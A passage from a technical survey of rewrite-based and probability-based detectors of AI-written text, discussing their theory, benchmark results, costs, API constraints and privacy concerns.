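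Suppose M is the horizontal axis of a graph and a human text is at (3, 4). Its projection onto M is (3, 0). If the rewriter then moves one unit left or right, the rewrite is at (2, 0) or (4, 0), and either point is about 4.12 from the human text. A machine text that starts at (3, 0) moves a distance of only 1.

Proposition 2 covers machine text written with a prompt the detector doesn't know. Such a prompt may shift the text to another part of M, so its distribution, q_prompt, may differ from q. If the random change e is never larger than ε, then:

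E_{X~p}|X − R(X)| − E_{X~q_prompt}|X − R(X)| ≥ E_{X~p}|X − Π(X)| − O(ε)

The difference in edits is at least the average distance from human text to M, minus a term of order ε. In the example, this lower bound is 4 − 1 = 3, and the actual difference is 3.12. The prompt doesn't matter as long as the resulting text stays in M.

### How much the assumptions already contain

A machine text is its own projection, so the formula R(x) = Π(x) + e becomes R(x) = x + e. Proposition 2 requires e to be small, so it assumes that rewriting changes machine text very little, which is much of what it is meant to explain. The new result is that human text must change by at least its distance from M.

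That conclusion depends on every rewrite being in M. A rewriter that corrects two commas in a student's essay probably hasn't turned it into something the model would have written. If the rewriter returned every passage unchanged, human and machine text would both score zero.

A rewriter that edits freely makes human and machine text harder to tell apart. If it moves 20 units along the axis instead of one, the human text changes by 20.4 and the machine text by 20. Proposition 1 still holds, but the difference has shrunk from 3.12 to 0.4, and ordinary variation between rewrites could easily hide it. Proposition 2 now gives a lower bound of 4 − 20 = −16 on the difference, which is uninformative. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend prompts that preserve the passage's meaning.

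They acknowledge that they simplified these assumptions to build intuition, and they offer a less restrictive version in which human and machine texts lie on curved surfaces and the machine surface has fewer dimensions. Only a small share of human texts can then lie close to the machine surface, just as a thin strip around a line covers little of a sheet of paper. Given one human text and one machine text, the human text changes more with probability at least 1 − O(ε₀^κ). The exponent κ is the difference in dimensions, about 1.5 to 2 in earlier measurements, and ε₀ is an upper bound on the average change to machine text, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two texts.

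This version still assumes that machine text changes little. Zhou and colleagues tested this on machine texts from four models in 21 subject areas and found that the average change ranged from 3% to 29% of the largest distance. Before it is multiplied by an unknown constant, the error term is 1% for a change of 10% with κ at 2, and about 15% for a change of 29% with κ at 1.5. These measurements would be more informative alongside the change to human texts, because one very unusual text could make the largest distance huge and every percentage small.

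The paper's experiments also use a different setup from its theory. In the theory, the source model does the rewriting, so the rewrites resemble its own writing. In the experiments, Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, rewrote text from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models. For the theory to apply, Gemma's rewrites would have to resemble what each of those models writes.

### Does rewriting lead to a shared region?

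*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support to the idea that rewriting draws texts into a limited region. Several open and commercial models paraphrased human texts 15 times in a row, and the results settled into a small set of recurring versions. Switching between models or prompts along the way disrupted this pattern only slightly, so different models may share part of the region.

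However, a detector usually looks at a single rewrite, and a model's answer to a question has not been through 15 rounds of paraphrasing. Even when repeated rewriting settles into a cycle, with the model turning version A into version B and then B back into A, each rewrite could still involve many edits.

Liu (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Framework for Rewrite-Based Human-text Detection via Knockoff Filtering*, offers an explanation that fits such a cycle. It treats a machine text T and its rewrite R as roughly exchangeable, meaning that either could equally well have been the original. Human text, by contrast, shifts towards the model's distribution when a model rewrites it. The exact condition for machine text is:

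P(T) × K(R | T) = P(R) × K(T | R)

P is the probability that the source model writes a text, and K is the probability that the rewriter turns one text into the other. If the condition holds, the original should be more probable than its rewrite about as often as it is less probable. The two texts need not be similar, so the useful evidence would be whether rewriting raises or lowers the probability, but most revision-based detectors measure how much the text changes.

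Liu tested this with a Gemma rewriter on text from three other models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini and Llama. When the score was the difference in likelihood between the original and the rewrite, it was positive for 50% to 51% of the texts. That is close to the predicted half, although part of the balance may come from a correction that subtracts an average score measured on machine texts. With a signed version of the learned distance from *Learn-to-Distance*, the score was positive for only 29% to 31%. The balance therefore depends on the score, but if the original and the rewrite were exactly exchangeable, it would appear with any score that changes sign when the two are swapped.

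### Probable, good or merely polished?

In the Raidar paper, Mao and colleagues say a model changes machine text less because that text is "high-quality input with inherently lower loss". Loss here is the average surprise per token, so low-loss text is text to which the model assigns a high probability. They expect this to carry over between models that generate text one token at a time. *Variation is the Key* (2026) bases its detector, VaryBalance, on the same observation that machine text differs less from its rewrites than human text does.

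The explanation combines a claim about how probable the text is with one about how good it is, but a probable sentence can be dull, and a well-made one can be improbable because it is surprising. Mao and colleagues asked three people to compare 20 pairs of human and machine texts from each of two datasets. The readers preferred the machine text in 53.3% of comparisons for Yelp reviews and 26.7% for scientific abstracts. They usually preferred the human abstracts, yet Raidar could still tell the two kinds apart fairly well. The rewriter therefore isn't responding simply to quality as readers judge it, though the percentages are rough with so few readers and texts.

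The amount of revision may instead reflect how polished and correct a text already is. A model prompted with "Help me polish this" fixes awkward phrasing, informal language and mistakes, which are more common in human drafts. It would therefore change human text more even if it had no particular tendency to preserve machine text. GECScore's results support this explanation, since it works well using only grammar corrections.

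The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | If the rewriter is not the source model | For a careful human writer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap and shared phrases (continuation) | Weaker detection if the models prefer different words | False alarms if the wording is predictable |
| Projection | No guarantee unless the models write similar text | More edits than machine text, unless the writing already resembles it |
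| Probable text | Works if the rewriter also finds the text probable | Few edits to predictable wording, more to unusual wording |
| Polish and correctness | Any competent editor should work, but badly written machine text may look human | Few edits even to unusual wording, so false alarms are likely |

### Testing the predictions on other models

Results with different rewriters support more than one explanation. CodeLlama was much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at detecting programs that CodeLlama had written, as the projection account predicts. But GECScore also worked well with CoEdIT-L, which had written none of the machine texts, and that fits the polish account better.

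Raidar's results on the small model Ada are harder to interpret. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter, Raidar detected Ada's text better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's own when its classifier was trained on text from the model being tested. Projection and polish both imply that Ada's text should be harder to detect, because it is less like GPT-3.5 Turbo's and probably less polished. But a trained classifier can learn any consistent difference, including that the rewriter changes Ada's text more than it changes human text. Scores on Ada's text fell sharply when the classifier was trained on other models' text instead, so the pattern of edits probably differed between models.

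Mao and colleagues also tested their detector on student essays written by Claude, again using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the rewriter. F1 was 57.8, compared with 64.8 on their main essay dataset. Machine text may attract fewer edits on average "regardless of the models used", as they claim, but the signal was weak in this test.

If a model changes its own writing least, counting edits should also reveal which model wrote a passage. Roy and colleagues tested this by naming the rewriter that made the fewest edits as the author, and the method did worse than guessing. This is weak evidence against the idea. The paper gives "GPT variants" as its example of the rewriters, but only one of the six source models was a GPT model. If every rewriter was a GPT model, the method could not have named the true author of most texts.

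### What happens to a careful writer?

Mao and colleagues tested Raidar on writing of different skill levels, using abstracts of ICLR papers and 200 school essays at about eighth-grade level. A classifier trained and tested on the essays had an F1 of 98.8, and one trained and tested on the abstracts had an F1 of 82.0. A classifier trained on abstracts scored 81.2 on the essays.

Mao and colleagues conclude that a model rewriting text changes human writing more than machine writing, whether or not the writer is skilled. The scores suggest that some of the signal remains in expert writing, which polishing alone doesn't explain well. Yet the school essays were much easier to separate from machine text when the classifier had trained on similar essays, which fits the idea that rough writing attracts more edits. The datasets differ in subject, length and the prompts used to generate the machine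 texts, so skill may not explain the difference.

A better test would change the polish of a text without changing its author. Professional editors could correct human passages while keeping their style, and researchers could add ordinary mistakes to machine passages. If the model then changed the corrected human texts as little as the original machine texts, the detector would be measuring polish. If the model still changed the human texts more, something else about machine writing would have to explain the difference.

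## Does training the rewriter or the distance close the gap?

Rewriters tend to change machine text less than human text, but the difference is often small and varies by subject. Learning to Rewrite uses labelled texts to train the rewriter, while Learn-to-Distance uses them to train the measure that compares a passage with its rewrites. VaryBalance scores the passage and its rewrites with a separate open model, without any training. In their own tests, all three score higher than text-only detectors, but each needs more than black-box access.

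### Training the rewriter

A limit on edits that works for product reviews may not work for climate reports. Hao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Rewrite*, fine-tuned the open model Llama-3-8B to make many edits to human text and few to machine text, so that one threshold would suit every subject. Their goal was to maximise:

D(x_h, F(x_h)) − D(x_m, F(x_m))

Here x_h is a human text, x_m is a machine text, F is the rewriter, and D is the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text.

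Training improves a model in many tiny steps, but a tiny step usually leaves the edit distance exactly the same, so the distance gives no direction to follow. Hao and colleagues therefore use a substitute, the loss L(x). This is the rewriter's average surprise per token when the "correct" rewrite is the original text x. A low loss means the rewriter is likely to return the text unchanged. Training minimises:

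Σ y × L(x)

where y is 1 for machine text and −1 for human text.

This formula lets the loss on human text grow without limit. In the 2024 preprint of the same name, Li, Hao and colleagues describe a run that went wrong after about 1,500 steps. The rewriter became wordy even with machine text, and AUROC on five subjects was only 0.62. They prevented this with a cut-off t. A human text affects training only while its loss is below t, and a machine text only while its loss is above t. If t is 2, training raises the loss of a human text at 1.5 but ignores one at 2.6, which is already high enough. Average AUROC was 0.901 with the cut-off, compared with 0.856 for a model from before the collapse.

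In one example, a human-written sentence claims that poverty is "lower than at any time in human history". Before training, the edit distance was 0.69 for the human sentence and 0.58 for GPT-4o's version of it. After training, it was 0.53 for the human sentence and 0 for GPT-4o's. The rewriter edited the human sentence less than before, so the gap widened only because it stopped changing GPT-4o's version.

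The dataset has 200 human paragraphs from each of 21 subjects, ranging from court rulings to food reviews. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each rewrote every paragraph, following an instruction drawn at random from a list of 200. Including the originals, that makes 21,000 texts, averaging 120 words.

The machine texts are therefore revisions of human paragraphs. The detector uses one of the 200 instructions, "Refine this for me please", as its prompt. A paragraph that a model has just refined has less left to refine, which may help any revision-based detector on this dataset.

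### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Hao and colleagues trained on 70% of the dataset and tested on the rest. They also tested on M4, an existing collection covering five subjects in English, with machine text mostly from other models. The table gives AUROC. "Small" versions have about a quarter as many trainable parameters.

| Detector | Same 21 subjects | M4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B trained as a classifier | 0.977 | 0.143 |
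| Llama-3-8B classifier, small | 0.802 | 0.345 |
| Learning to Rewrite | 0.901 | 0.656 |
| Learning to Rewrite, small | 0.832 | 0.740 |
| Raidar with untrained Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.693 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.671 | 0.641 |

On familiar subjects, training the rewriter raised AUROC by 10 points. The largest gain was on program code, from 0.384 to 0.838. The paper states that the trained rewriter beat Raidar on all 21 subjects, but on educational texts the untrained rewriter was slightly ahead, 0.968 to 0.964.

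On M4, the standard version did worse than the untrained rewriter. Only versions with fewer trainable parameters did better than the untrained rewriter, and the largest improvement in the table is under five points. Across the four sizes Hao and colleagues tried, adding parameters raised the score on familiar text and lowered it on M4, so someone without labelled examples of the new kind of text would not know which size to choose. The training data mattered even more. After training on MAGE, another public dataset, the standard version scored 0.496 on M4, no better than guessing.

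The classifier scored 0.143 on M4, whereas one that had learned nothing useful would score about 0.5. It ranked 86% of pairs the wrong way round, so it detected a consistent difference between human and machine texts but scored them in the wrong direction. Hao and colleagues attribute the low score to overfitting, but they don't explain this reversal. Until someone does, the 51-point lead over this classifier is weak evidence that training a rewriter generalises better than training a classifier.

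### Training the distance

Zhou and colleagues leave the rewriter alone and train the comparison. In their geometric theory, the texts a model can write form a region M. Proposition 3 describes the best possible distance, assuming that distances range from 0 to some maximum C:

- d(X, Y) = 0 if X and Y are both in M
- d(X, Y) = C if one of them is in M and the other is human text outside M

Any distance with these values gives the largest possible gap between the average changes to human and machine text. The gap can't exceed C, because no human text can score above C and no machine text below 0. The ideal distance reaches that limit. Rewrites and machine texts always lie in M, so every machine text scores 0. Under the less restrictive version of the theory, human texts almost never lie in M, so almost all of them score C.

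This ideal distance amounts to a perfect detector, because the rewrite is always in M and the result depends only on whether the original passage is also in M. The proposition gives training a target, but it doesn't show that comparing a passage with its rewrite is better than examining the passage alone.

The distance that Zhou and colleagues train is:

d_φ(X₁, X₂) = | log p_φ(X₁) / len(X₁) − log p_φ(X₂) / len(X₂) |

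Here p_φ is a language model with trainable parameters φ, and len is the number of tokens. The formula compares only average log probabilities, so two unrelated texts could have a distance of zero. If a human passage averages −2.9 per token and its rewrite averages −2.1, the distance is 0.8. If a machine passage averages −2.2 and its rewrite averages −2.1, the distance is 0.1.

Training chooses φ to maximise the difference between the two groups:

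E_human[ (1/K) Σₖ d_φ(X, X̃ₖ) ] − E_machine[ (1/K) Σₖ d_φ(X, X̃ₖ) ]

where X̃₁ to X̃ₖ are K rewrites of X. Gemma 2 9B writes four rewrites of each passage, and a second copy of it serves as the starting point for p_φ. The trained copy should give machine texts nearly equal average probabilities and human texts much lower ones. It no longer has to be good at predicting language.

Most of the accuracy comes from this training. In 27 tests on three newer models, the same formula with an untrained Gemma averaged an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.986 after training. The trained version did about equally well on text generated at temperatures not in its training data.

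### Comparison with a trained probability detector

The strongest rival in these tests is ImBD, from Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Imitate Before Detect*. It fine-tunes a scoring model on 500 pairs, each consisting of a human passage and GPT-3.5's polished version of it. Training maximises the average of:

log σ( β log [p(x_m) / p₀(x_m)] − β log [p(x_h) / p₀(x_h)] )

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is its original state, x_m is the polished text and x_h is the human text. β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training on this objective increases the probability that the model assigns to the polished text relative to the human text. ImBD then computes Fast-DetectGPT's score with the trained model.

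Chen, Zhu and colleagues designed ImBD to detect text that a model has revised, in which human content can mislead a probability-based detector. On news articles, averaged over six source models, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.971 when the model continued an article's opening words but 0.450 when it rewrote the whole article. ImBD scored above 0.999 on the continuations and 0.874 on the rewrites, while DNA-GPT scored 0.893 and 0.410.

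Zhou and colleagues compared Learn-to-Distance with ImBD and other detectors on the dataset from *Learning to Rewrite*. All the detectors in the table used Gemma 2 9B to rewrite or score texts. Those that needed training were trained on about half of the subjects and tested on the others. For the GPT and Gemini columns, the training texts also came from a different source model than the test texts. The figures are AUROC averaged over 21 subjects.

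| Detector | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Distance | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| ImBD | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.959 | 0.926 |
| Raidar | 0.745 | 0.730 | 0.678 | 0.784 |
| Revise-Detect | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.756 | 0.656 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.639 | 0.688 | 0.853 | 0.961 |
| Binoculars | 0.618 | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.957 |

Learn-to-Distance has the highest average in every column. On GPT-3.5 Turbo's text, it led on 18 of the 21 subjects, and ImBD led on the other three.

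The ranking of the untrained detectors depends on the source model. Revise-Detect beat Fast-DetectGPT by four points on GPT-3.5 Turbo's text but trailed it by 30 points on Gemini's, where Fast-DetectGPT also beat ImBD. Results from only one of these source models therefore can't establish whether revision generally works better than reading probabilities.

Learn-to-Distance outperforms ImBD, which Zhou and colleagues take as evidence that rewriting works better than using probabilities. But Learn-to-Distance also uses probabilities, and its training objective differs from ImBD's. The paper does not test the trained scorer on the passage alone, which would show what the rewrites add.

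Liu reran the test on 19 of the same subjects and gave ImBD rewrites as well, subtracting the rewrite's score from the passage's. The aim was to pick out human texts while keeping machine texts to 20% of those accepted. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the source model, Learn-to-Distance accepted 83% of the human texts, ImBD 68% and plain likelihood 22%. All three used rewrites, so rewriting can't explain Learn-to-Distance's lead here. The test was lenient by the standards of a teacher or editor, because even the best detector rejected 17% of human texts.

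Zhou and colleagues also report that their method beat Learning to Rewrite on 20 of 21 subjects. The comparison is only approximate, because they copied Learning to Rewrite's scores from the earlier paper instead of running the method themselves, and it used a different rewriter.

### Results on newer models

A second set of tests covers Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model rewrote, polished or expanded human texts from three datasets: news, Wikipedia and stories. The trained detectors learned from two datasets and faced the third. These are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and task:

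| Detector | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-to-Distance | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| ImBD | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.950 |
| Raidar | 0.887 | 0.861 | 0.891 |
| Revise-Detect | 0.647 | 0.644 | 0.641 |
| Binoculars | 0.661 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.666 |

The last figure excludes the AUROC of 0.000 that the paper reports for Fast-DetectGPT on stories polished by Gemini. The paper includes this zero in an average, but it is probably a missing value, because Binoculars, a similar method, scored 0.832 on the same texts.

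AdaDetectGPT, a trained variant of Fast-DetectGPT, has identical scores for news and Wikipedia in all nine settings, so one row is probably a copy of the other. In three of the four sets of results on the 21 subjects, at least seven baselines also have identical scores for technical writing and travel.

Many scores in these tables are just above 0.5, but apart from a few zeros, none is below it. Fast-DetectGPT did score below 0.5 on similar texts in the tests by Hao and colleagues and by Chen, Zhu and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues may have reversed the scores of detectors that ranked texts backwards, which would make weak baselines look better than they were. None of these problems affects the lead over ImBD and Raidar much.

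The headline gains of 54% to 75% are relative. Each is the improvement over the best rival's score divided by the gap between that score and a perfect one, so going from 0.98 to 0.99 counts as a 50% gain.

### Scoring rewrites with a separate model

*Variation is the Key* describes VaryBalance, which asks a rewriter to "Revise this text" several times. A small open model then computes the log perplexity of the original, ℓ₀, and of each rewrite, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. The detector measures how far the rewrites are from the original:

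MSD = (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ₀)²

The paper calls this the "mean standard deviation", though it is a mean squared difference. The final score is:

score = exp(s × MSD) × ℓ₀

where s is 1 if the original has a higher log perplexity than the average rewrite, and −1 if it has a lower one. The paper's two formulas place the brackets differently. This version follows the second, which fits the description of MSD as amplifying the log perplexity. A higher score suggests human text.

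Suppose a human text has a log perplexity of 3.0 and its two rewrites have 2.4 and 2.5. The MSD is 0.305, and the score is 3.0 × 1.36 = 4.07. A machine text at 2.2 with rewrites at 2.3 and 2.25 has an MSD of 0.006, so its score stays at about 2.19. The two texts differ by 0.8 in log perplexity but by 1.88 in score. In a preliminary study of 400 pairs of answers, the average MSD was around 0.34 for human texts and 0.009 for machine texts.

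On Reddit posts, VaryBalance had an AUROC between 0.908 and 0.987 across three source models, compared with 0.676 to 0.985 for Binoculars and 0.622 to 0.704 for DNA-GPT. The advertised 34.3% gain over Binoculars is a relative gain on text from Grok, where VaryBalance scored 0.908 and Binoculars 0.676, an absolute difference of 23 points. On text from GPT-4o mini, VaryBalance led by only 0.2 points.

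Log perplexity alone provides most of this accuracy. An expanded version of the score, meant for social media, multiplies MSD by the ratio of MSD to the variance among the rewrites.

| Score | Reddit posts | Student essays | Machine-rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log perplexity alone | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.812 |
| VaryBalance | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.910 |
| VaryBalance, expanded | 0.986 | 0.996 | 0.930 |

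The rewrites added nothing on essays, about three points on Reddit posts and ten points on machine-rewritten text. On Reddit posts, scoring with Qwen3-0.6B worked better than scoring with Falcon-7B, an older model more than ten times as large. Binoculars normally uses Falcon-7B, so a better scorer may explain part of VaryBalance's lead.

VaryBalance had the highest AUROC in six of eight tests in Arabic, Bulgarian, Urdu and Chinese. However, four rival detectors have almost identical Urdu and Chinese scores for ChatGPT's text and Qwen's, which suggests another copying error.

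### What the extra accuracy requires

| Detector | Trains on labelled texts? | Reads token probabilities to judge a passage? | What needs an open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Rewrite | Yes | No | Training the rewriter |
| Learn-to-Distance | Yes | Yes | Training and running the scorer |
| VaryBalance | No | Yes | Running the scorer |
| ImBD | Yes | Yes | Training and running the scorer |

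Learning to Rewrite is the closest to a text-only method because, after training, it judges a passage by edits alone. But training it requires control over the rewriter's parameters, which black-box access does not provide. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written Hindi, lists this additional training as one of the approach's drawbacks.

Raidar and Revise-Detect better show what plain black-box querying can do, although Raidar also trains a small classifier. Both score far below the trained detectors in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Gemma is a small rewriter, but a larger commercial one might not help. When Hao and colleagues ran Raidar with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it averaged 0.757, four points lower than with Llama-3-8B.

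Someone with labelled texts and an open model can also use methods that involve no rewriting, such as ImBD and *Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026). *Steer-to-Detect* learns a vector from labelled texts and adds it to an open model's internal activations as the model reads a passage. This moves the activations for human and machine texts further apart, and the detector classifies the passage from the resulting activations without generating text.

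## What do these detectors cost, and what access do they need?

Text-only detectors usually cost more to run than detectors that read token probabilities, because they have a model write new text for every passage they check. A model can read a whole passage in one pass but has to generate text one token at a time, and API providers usually charge more for generated tokens than for tokens read.

### The cost of a 300-token passage

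The table shows the work needed to check one 300-token passage, assuming a rewrite is as long as the original. The figures exclude the short instruction in each call.

| Detector | Calls or passes | Tokens read | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-GPT, text-only, γ = 0.5, K = 10 | 10 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Revise-Detect or GECScore | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| Raidar, if it uses seven prompts | 7 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
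| GPT-Pat, with a 20-token question | 2 | 320 | 320 |
| Learn-to-Distance, four rewrites | 4 rewrites, 5 scoring passes | 2,700 | 1,200 |
| DetectGPT, 100 altered copies | 101 scoring passes | 30,300 | None by the scoring model |
| Fast-DetectGPT, one model | 1 | 300 | None |
| Binoculars | 2 | 600 | None |

The Raidar row covers only invariance, its simplest measurement. Each equivariance measurement takes four calls. DetectGPT needs a second model, T5, which generates roughly 4,500 tokens to fill the gaps in its altered copies.

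To convert these counts into dollars, suppose a commercial model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million tokens generated. These prices are illustrative, and real ones vary by model.

| Detector | One passage | One million passages |
|---|---|---|
| DNA-GPT | 0.90 cents | $9,000 |
| Revise-Detect or GECScore | 0.18 cents | $1,800 |
| Raidar, seven prompts | 1.26 cents | $12,600 |
| GPT-Pat | 0.19 cents | $1,920 |

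At these prices, a teacher could run DNA-GPT on 150 essays of 1,500 tokens each for about $7. A website checking a million short posts a day would pay $9,000 a day. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars run on open models, so they have no API fee, though someone has to provide the hardware.

A lower price per token would reduce all these totals but leave DNA-GPT five times as expensive as a single revision. A model that generates hidden reasoning before it answers could cost much more than the table shows if the provider charges for the reasoning tokens.

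If the API returns ten continuations for one prompt and charges for that prompt only once, DNA-GPT reads 150 tokens instead of 1,500, and the cost falls from 0.90 to 0.77 cents. Using five continuations instead of ten would halve the cost, and five is the lowest number that Yang and colleagues recommend.

Other methods are designed to use fewer model calls. *D&R* ("Disrupt-and-Recover") shuffles a passage within chunks, which needs no model, then calls a language model once to restore it. The detector measures how closely the restored text matches the original in meaning and structure. It should cost about as much as a single revision.

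*Efficient Detection of LLM-generated Texts with a Bayesian Surrogate Model* (Miao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger reduction in queries for DetectGPT's approach. On text from LLaMA models, its method could outperform DetectGPT with two or three queries instead of 200.

### How long a check takes

Zhou and colleagues report running times of 6.35 seconds for Raidar and 6.47 seconds for Learn-to-Distance, with Gemma 2 9B as the rewriter. They do not say how much text these times cover. If they are per passage, processing a million passages one after another would take about 75 days.

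Both detectors used the same rewrites, so the small difference suggests that generating the rewrites takes most of the time. Zhou and colleagues expect that vLLM, a program for running language models more efficiently, would reduce this time, but they did not use it in the tests.

They also varied the number of rewrites. Training time and memory use grew roughly in proportion to that number, while accuracy improved little after the first few. They chose four rewrites, and they recommend a rewriter with at least a billion parameters because smaller models often fail to produce reliable rewrites.

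Running time can also limit research. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested detectors on 10,000 texts from RAID, a benchmark with over ten million, because running them on more would have taken too long. The default settings in their toolkit, DetectZoo, reduce computation. DetectGPT makes 10 altered copies instead of about 100, most detectors process only the first 512 tokens, and revision-based detectors use small local models as rewriters.

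A cheaper set-up doesn't always reproduce the original accuracy. In DetectZoo's tests, GECScore with CoEdIT-L had an average AUROC of 0.45 on news and 0.43 on stories, slightly worse than guessing. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the original paper's result on news as 0.89. This gap contradicts the general claim that the toolkit reproduces published results. The original tests included the same small rewriter, so the problem may be in the new implementation.

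### What happens when an API limits access

Even an affordable method may be unusable if it needs a function that the API lacks. The table shows how four common limits affect the main types of detector.

| Limit | DNA-GPT | Text-only revision | Scoring with an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't set the temperature | Runs, but may lose accuracy | Runs, but may need a new threshold | No effect |
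| The API hides token probabilities | Only the text-only score works | No effect | No effect |
| The model only answers chat messages | Needs an instruction to continue the text | No effect | No effect |
| The source model is retired | Needs a substitute | No effect, unless it is also the rewriter | No effect |

DNA-GPT did better at lower temperatures in tests, but it has to use the default when a model rejects requests to set the temperature, as Claude Haiku 5.5 can. If the default makes the continuations more varied, the gap between human and machine endings may shrink. In Yang and colleagues' mathematical argument, if that gap halves, DNA-GPT needs four times as many continuations. Going from 10 to 40 would raise the illustrative price for a million passages from $9,000 to $36,000.

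DNA-GPT's WScore needs the probability of the text's original ending as well as the probabilities of the newly generated continuations. It therefore can't be used with an API that gives probabilities only for newly generated tokens, as OpenAI's chat API does.

Continuing a text is also harder with a chat model. Older completion models added words to the end of whatever they were given, but a chat model replies to a message, so it may repeat the opening or add a comment before it continues. If it repeats a 150-token opening and then writes 150 new tokens, the continuation is twice as long, which halves its contribution to the BScore unless the software removes the repeated part.

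Revision-based detectors have a similar problem when the rewriter adds comments such as "Here is the revised version", which count as edits. Zhou and colleagues therefore told the rewriter to return only the rewritten text, without explanations or alternatives. They also limited the rewrite to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the length of the original.

These detectors can mistake machine text for human text when the model refuses to revise or continue it. If a model refuses a passage about weapons, for example, its short apology will share almost no wording with the passage. A revision-based detector would treat this as heavy editing and DNA-GPT would find no matching phrases, so both would give a human-like score whoever wrote the passage. The software therefore needs to recognise refusals and exclude them.

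### When the model changes or disappears

Machine-written text can stay online long after its source model has been retired. For example, DNA-GPT can no longer query text-davinci-003 to check whether that model wrote an essay from 2023. A substitute model can continue the essay, but it may tend to use different wording.

Revision-based detectors don't need the source model, but they depend on their rewriter. A new rewriter may make more or less extensive edits, so the old threshold may no longer work. Setting a new one for GECScore takes about 256 labelled samples, which would cost less than 50 cents at the illustrative prices if each had 300 tokens. Raidar needs new rewrites of all its training texts and a newly trained classifier.

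Providers can also update a model without changing its name. When Yang and colleagues retested DNA-GPT after updates in spring 2023, its AUROC fell by less than one point, but that test covered only small updates over about a month.

The check also doesn't show whether an old threshold would still have worked. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but a fixed threshold will flag more human texts. The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate doesn't show this either, because its threshold is chosen from the new scores. Users of a commercial model would need to retest their threshold regularly on known human texts, while users of an open model can avoid this by keeping the same copy.

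### Sending someone else's writing to a company

A detector that uses a commercial API sends the passage to an outside company. The passage may come from a student's essay, an unpublished manuscript or a confidential peer review, and its author may not have agreed to share it. The company's terms and its contract with the user determine what it may do with the text.

The methods differ in how much of the passage they share with the company running the model. Revision-based detectors send the whole passage, and Raidar sends it once for every prompt. The text-only form of DNA-GPT sends the opening, which is half the passage when γ is 0.5, and the original prompt if it is known. The user's own computer can then compare the model's continuations with the true ending. Checking several suspected models may mean sending the opening to several companies.

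If a company trained a model on submitted text, future checks could become less reliable, because DNA-GPT can misclassify human writing as machine text when the model has memorised it. Removing names before submission protects the author only partly, and it changes the text being tested.

Running an open rewriter locally avoids sending the text to an outside service. Zhou and colleagues did this with Gemma, and GECScore can use CoEdIT-L. But anyone with the hardware to run a 9-billion-parameter rewriter can also run Fast-DetectGPT or Binoculars, which also keep the text local and don't need to generate any text.

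### Estimating probabilities by sampling

Some methods try to recover part of the probability information that closed models hide. POGER, the detector in *Ten Words Only Still Help* (2024), estimates the probabilities of a few words by generating them repeatedly. It works in three steps:

1. A second model, called a proxy, guides the choice of a small number of words from the passage, such as ten.
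2. The detector has the closed model write the next word many times from the text before each chosen word. The share of samples that match the actual word is an estimate of its probability.
3. A trained classifier combines the logarithms of these estimates with a numerical representation of the passage's meaning.

POGER thus needs only text from the closed model, but it is a supervised detector. *Ten Words Only Still Help* reports that it beat every baseline in two tests of distinguishing between several possible sources and generalised better to unfamiliar data.

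The estimates are rough unless the detector takes many samples. With 100 samples for each word, the estimate for a word with a true probability of 0.37 will typically be off by about 0.05. A word with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the samples. Its estimated probability is then zero, which has no logarithm, so the software has to substitute a small value. The counts also depend on the sampling temperature.

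Limiting the method to ten words reduces the number of samples from 30,000 (100 for each of a passage's 300 tokens) to 1,000. The cost depends on how the API charges for prompts. If every sample needs its own call and the average word has 150 tokens before it, the model processes 150,000 prompt tokens, and checking the passage costs about 15.5 cents at the illustrative prices. If the API returns 100 samples for one prompt and charges for that prompt once, the cost falls to 0.65 cents, less than DNA-GPT's.

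### Estimating the probabilities an API leaves out

*Glimpse* needs an API that returns more information: the probability of each token in a supplied passage and the highest token probabilities at each position (the top five by default). It estimates the rest of the distribution at each position and passes the result to an existing method such as Fast-DetectGPT.

The simplest version assumes that probabilities beyond the top K shrink by a constant factor λ:

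p(k) = p_K × λ^(k−K), for k > K

Here k is a token's rank, p(k) is its probability and p_K is the lowest probability the API returned. The software sets λ so that all the probabilities add up to one.

In the earlier "President" example, the top three probabilities were 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for all other tokens. With a long list, 0.11 × λ / (1 − λ) has to equal 0.28, so λ is about 0.72. The fourth token then gets a probability of 0.079 and the fifth 0.057. The identities of these tokens don't matter, because Fast-DetectGPT's mean and standard deviation depend only on the probabilities.

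The table gives average AUROC on news, stories and biomedical answers written by ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Detector | Scoring model or rewriter | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT with *Glimpse* | GPT-4 | 0.955 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with *Glimpse* | GPT-3.5 | 0.954 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with *Glimpse* | Babbage (1.3 billion parameters) | 0.919 |
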